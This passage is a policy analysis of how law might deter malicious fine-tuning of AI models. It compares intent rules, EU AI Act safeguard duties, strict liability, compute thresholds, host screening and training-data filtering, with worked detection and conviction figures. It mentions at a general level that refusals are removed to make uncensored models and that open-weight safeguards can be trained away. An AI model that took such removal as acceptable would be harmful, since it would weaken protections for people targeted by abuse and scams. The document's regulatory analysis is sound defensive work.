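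Many uncensored models have lawful uses. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend them and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful ends.

### Two meanings of "distributed"

Thousands of people do most of this fine-tuning separately, with no common plan. Each has a different state of mind, so a rule that depends on intent requires a new inquiry for every trainer.

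Strangers can also train a single model together. In 2025 the US company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a language model, with help from outside volunteers, whose computers generated practice answers for the model to learn from. In a project like this, a coordinator usually chooses the data and the reward, and the volunteers may never look at either.

Suppose 200 people lend their graphics cards to a project to improve a coding model. In the third week, the coordinator changes the reward to favor working malware and announces it in a chat channel that only 12 of them read. The coordinator acts with purpose. Any of the 12 who continue know what they are helping to make, and a prosecutor might argue that they have joined the plan. The other 188 supply most of the computing power but have no guilty state of mind.

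An intent rule can be applied to that project because one person made the decision. EU regulators would probably look to the same person. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the coordinator of a collaborative project is usually the model's provider, though sometimes the group itself may be. An intent rule is harder to apply to a model with no coordinator. If five strangers each merge someone else's model into their own and publish the result, the last model may have a prohibited capability that none of them intended.

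### Illustration: screening 100,000 fine-tunes

Authorities or hosts might try to find malicious models automatically. Suppose a host holds 100,000 fine-tuned models, 500 of them made for a criminal purpose, and a detector catches half of those 500 but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Not malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 995 | 1,245 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 98,505 | 98,755 |
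| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 250 of the 1,245 flagged models, or 20%, are malicious. A flag might justify a closer look, but it falls far short of proof, even in a civil case. At an hour per flagged model, one reviewer would need about eight months to check them all, and 250 malicious models would still be online.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more malicious models. If the detector caught all 500 malicious models but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, 33% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only half of the malicious models but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about 72% of its flags would be correct.

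The answer also depends on how common malicious models are. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports figures for a related group, uncensored models, which made up 11,598 of more than 700,000 text models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. If the detector looked for uncensored models with the same error rates, about 46% of its flags would be correct. Even the correct flags would not show that a model's maker meant harm.

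A detector's published accuracy may not carry over to a new collection of models. People checked a sample of the labels from Wang and colleagues' AI classifier and found that about 88% of its "harmful" labels were right. But a keyword search had selected the models, and the classifier labeled 83% of them harmful. On a host's whole collection, where most models are harmless, a larger share of its "harmful" labels would probably be wrong.

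A detector mostly measures capability, so it would flag a model that a forum moderator trained to generate abuse as readily as one trained by a harasser. Security researchers and people who build filters would therefore have to answer false alarms far more often than people who fine-tune models on recipes.

### Illustration: the chance of a conviction

Suppose the authorities have a 0.2 chance of detecting a given malicious model. If they detect it, they have a 0.3 chance of identifying its maker. If they identify the maker, they have a 0.5 chance of proving the offense, including intent. These numbers are also invented.

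$$0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.03$$

Three in 100 malicious trainers would be convicted. Identifying them is a bigger obstacle than proving intent. If the legislature dropped the intent requirement and the chance of proof rose to 90%, the conviction rate would rise to only 5.4%. If hosts instead verified uploaders' identities and the chance of identification rose to 90%, the conviction rate would rise to 9%, even with the intent requirement in place. Doubling the maximum sentence would leave the rate at 3%, and criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

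The average also hides large differences. Someone who sells adapters openly and takes card payments might face chances of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, which multiply to about 50%. A person who releases ten malicious models, each with a separate 3% chance of leading to a conviction, has about a 26% chance of at least one. (The true figure is probably lower, because a disguise that works once tends to work again.)

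Some evidence on deterrence comes from the posting of fake sexual images, not from model training. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on April 28, 2025, and MrDeepfakes, a large website for such images, closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened on three other sites. They used activity in each site's other pornographic sections to estimate how many posts its deepfake section would have received without the vote and the closure.

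Posting rose above the estimate on all three sites. One gained an average of 737 posts a week, and a request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained about 3,300. Of the opening posts the researchers sampled on that board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone. The law evidently did not deter these people. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied sites where MrDeepfakes users might have gone, so we cannot tell from their figures whether total posting across all sites rose or fell. Activity on one site had also started to climb before the House vote. And they measured the response to a new law and a closure, before anyone could have seen many prosecutions.

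### What intent rules do well

An intent rule spares people who give a model a prohibited capability by accident, which most people would think fair. It also protects researchers who make a model dangerous in order to measure the danger. In the US, it is easier to reconcile with free speech.

An intent rule places little burden on ordinary developers. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write recipes does not have to register it, test it for malware or hire a lawyer. This matters because so many trainers are individuals who have released one model.

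Intent-based rules are also well suited to prosecuting sellers who operate openly. Wang and colleagues found a campaign that linked 668 models across three platforms to a custom training service, which had completed 914 commissions. If any of those commissions were for something illegal, the customers' requests, the prices and the finished adapters would be the kind of evidence a prosecutor needs.

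Production is also concentrated. By 10a Labs' count, 22 accounts made 31% of the original uncensored models. A few well-chosen prosecutions could therefore affect more models than one would expect from the 3%, if the people behind such accounts had committed an offense. Many probably have not, since removing refusals is usually lawful.

### Anonymity, borders and copies

An uploader may be known only by a username and a disposable email address, and may live in a country where training the model is not a crime. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) notes that the people who modify models range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world. If a woman in Leeds finds an adapter trained to depict her on an American host, and a man in a third country uploaded it, the police need help from two foreign governments before they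 can read his messages.

*It Takes a Forum* (2026) reproduces a 4chan conversation from September 2025 in which a user recommends a skilled maker of adapters who distributes them only through peer-to-peer file sharing "because he is American". This is one anonymous remark, but it suggests that the threat of liability may have changed how he distributed his adapters more than whether he made them.

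Proof of intent also tends to come late. A law against making a model lets police act before anyone generates an image, but they often learn of the model only after someone has used it. By then other people may have copies, and convicting the maker would not remove those copies.

Civitai's ban on models of real people shows how quickly banned models can reappear on another host. The company blamed new laws and pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organized an archive during that time. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they moved more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face.

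Other counts support this. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines sexual image models that 4chan users shared, almost all of them through one archive. Of the models in that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original host at least once but were still available for download. Wang and colleagues found that 12% of the models in their much broader collection had remained available after a ban.

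Intent rules are especially weak against the people who spread copies. Three accounts made 52% of the repackaged text models that 10a Labs counted. Stopping them would affect more copies than stopping hundreds of individual producers. But one of the three converts models of every kind, more than 26,000 so far, and the uncensored ones are incidental. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that such a person had a harmful purpose, or even knew what a given file could do.

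### Rules that do not depend on intent

A safeguards duty like the EU's does not require proof of intent. It works best against a company that wants to stay in business and does little about an anonymous trainer, whom an authority must still detect and identify.

Open-weight releases are an awkward case because users can train the safeguards away, but Recital 12 of the European Union's regulation does not exempt them. Providers must take account of foreseeable attempts to get around their protections without significant technical modification. If someone reports that users have succeeded, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. For providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, the recital suggests following up and reporting misuse.

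A company that has released open weights would presumably have to replace the download with a repaired version and warn its users. It might also have to ask hosts to remove harmful variants it knows about. Requiring it to recall every copy would be unreasonable. Providers had until December 2, 2026, to comply (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026), so it is too early to judge the prohibition by its results.

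**Strict liability** requires no guilty state of mind, so as a criminal rule it would punish the man in Cardiff even if his tutor's malware was an accident. It is easier to defend as a rule about compensation, since somebody has to bear the victim's loss. But an anonymous trainer is as hard to sue as to prosecute, and a hobbyist may have no money. The rule would probably lead honest companies to buy insurance or stop releasing weights without stopping people with bad aims.

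**Compute thresholds** regulate a model according to how much computation went into training it. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's indicative test, someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If that person cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of a fixed amount instead. That amount is a threshold in the Act for the most advanced models, and a lower threshold in the Commission's guidelines for other general-purpose models.

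Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, times the amount of training text, *D*. Further training leaves *N* almost unchanged, so it cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{N \times D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{N \times D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose developers trained a base model on 15 trillion word fragments. A man fine-tunes it on 1,000 scam messages of 500 fragments each, going through them three times, for a total of 1.5 million fragments. This uses one ten-millionth of the original compute. To reach the threshold, he would need about 5 trillion fragments, more than three million times as many.

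The European Commission deliberately set a high compute threshold. According to its *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning will fall below it, so that developers can build on existing models without heavy burdens. The guidelines describe the test as mainly forward-looking, because modifications may use more compute in the future. Developers who exceed the threshold usually have to document their changes and new data and respect copyright. Only those who modify one of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce its wider risks. The threshold is a sensible way to decide who must file paperwork, but it is almost useless for judging whether a model is dangerous, because an adapter for abuse images needs very little compute.

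**Duties on hosts** have the advantage that large hosts are few and easy to find. *From Celebrities to Anyone* examines an archive of models, 99.6% of which first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. It concludes that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards achieves little. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) similarly holds distribution platforms principally responsible for making models accessible, though it holds developers responsible for creating them.

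The UK's exemption, which protects a host until it knows what a file is, does not require such checks, though they can work to some extent. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make photorealistic pictures of minors. But Wang and colleagues later labeled 1,105 models across the eight sites they studied as placing minors in sexual contexts, a category that is not limited to photorealistic pictures.

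A host can block an exact copy of a model by its hash, but repackaging the model in another format changes the hash, and people repackage each uncensored text model about 2.4 times on average. Users may also leave strict hosts for lax ones. On 4chan, sharing of models and other tools rose briefly about two months after Civitai's ban. A host that screens uploads will also make the kind of mistakes shown in the first illustration, so uploaders need a quick way to appeal.

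**Upstream measures** apply to the company that makes the base model. For example, it could remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance* with text related to biological threats. Their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text and did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

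Filtering also protects against anonymous and foreign trainers, because it makes the base model less useful to them. It should work best where the missing material is hard to find. Nude pictures are easy to find, and a trainer needs only a few dozen photos of a woman to teach a model her face, so filtering protects her much less. Filtering also does nothing about base models that are already public.

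| Approach | What someone must prove | Effect on honest developers | Effect on anonymous or foreign trainers | Does it work before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent rule | Purpose or knowledge | Very small | Weak | Sometimes, if police hear of the model early |
| Safeguards duty | Foreseeable harm and inadequate protection | Moderate: testing and repairs | Weak | Yes, for companies that comply |
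| Strict liability | The forbidden result | Heavy: liability for accidents | Weak | Only by making people more careful |
| Compute threshold | The amount of training | None for most | None for most | Yes, but it misses nearly all fine-tuning |
| Duties on hosts | Failure to check or remove files | Some delays and wrongful removals | Moderate, until they move to another host | Yes, if checks come before publication |
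| Filtering by base developers | Failure to filter, if the law requires it | Some lawful knowledge lost | Strongest where the material is hard to find | Yes, but not for models already released |

### Three proposals for regulating fine-tuning

*The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg) proposes a hybrid test to fix the main weakness of the compute threshold. The test combines compute with "consequence scanning", a structured review of whether a change introduces or increases risks. A tiny training run could then count as a substantial modification because of its effect on risk.

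Anyone who makes such a modification would become a provider under the AI Act. They would also count as a "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which lets people claim for harm from defective products, including software, without proving fault. To share the work of compliance, the base developer would test its model in general conditions and the modifier would test the new version for its intended use. If the base model behaves well in standard tests and the modified one does not, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. They also want a public database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small companies, which would remain liable.

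This would work well for a bank that fine-tunes a chatbot badly, but it would help less with a nudification adapter. The directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers medically recognized psychological harm but not a breach of privacy by itself. A photographer who sells nude pictures of a woman through a website might have to compensate her, but a hobbyist who gives the adapter away probably would not.

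Williams and colleagues would place duties on base developers before placing them on the people who modify models. They compare three options: regulating modifiers, requiring base developers to reduce the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer rules about civil liability. They recommend guidance for everyone now, and say that any regulation of base developers should require them to address some of the risks of later modification. Governments should then monitor modifiers and be ready to place targeted duties on those who can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing a modified model for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

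This order makes sense because base developers are few and usually have money and expertise. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these developers cannot predict every modification and may respond by restricting useful ones. A regulator with power only over base developers also could not step in directly when their measures failed. The proposal therefore leaves room for intent offenses, because someone who deliberately defeats a reasonable safeguard does something the base developer could not prevent.

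Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that the law is wrong to treat fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, because fine-tuning changes what the model can do. Under Zhang's proposal, responsibility would depend on who controls that change. People who fine-tune models would owe a duty of care throughout the process and be separately responsible for their data. They would be liable for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, whether or not they foresaw them. They would also have to disclose risks and keep records.

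Under this test, the man in Cardiff might have to pay for damage that his tutor's malware caused. Researchers have warned since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a court could find the problem foreseeable and ask why he did not run a simple check before release. The court would not have to decide whether he wanted the malware.

The duty to keep records could also help courts when they must decide what someone intended. An honest developer could show what was in the dataset and why she chose it. Someone with a criminal aim would probably keep no records or false ones, but a prosecutor might find missing or false records easier to prove than the aim. The duty would burden hobbyists considerably, though, and defendants would object that the law had forced them to create evidence against themselves. A legislature could reduce both problems by limiting the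 duty to people who sell models or access to them, since most sellers already have to keep accounts.
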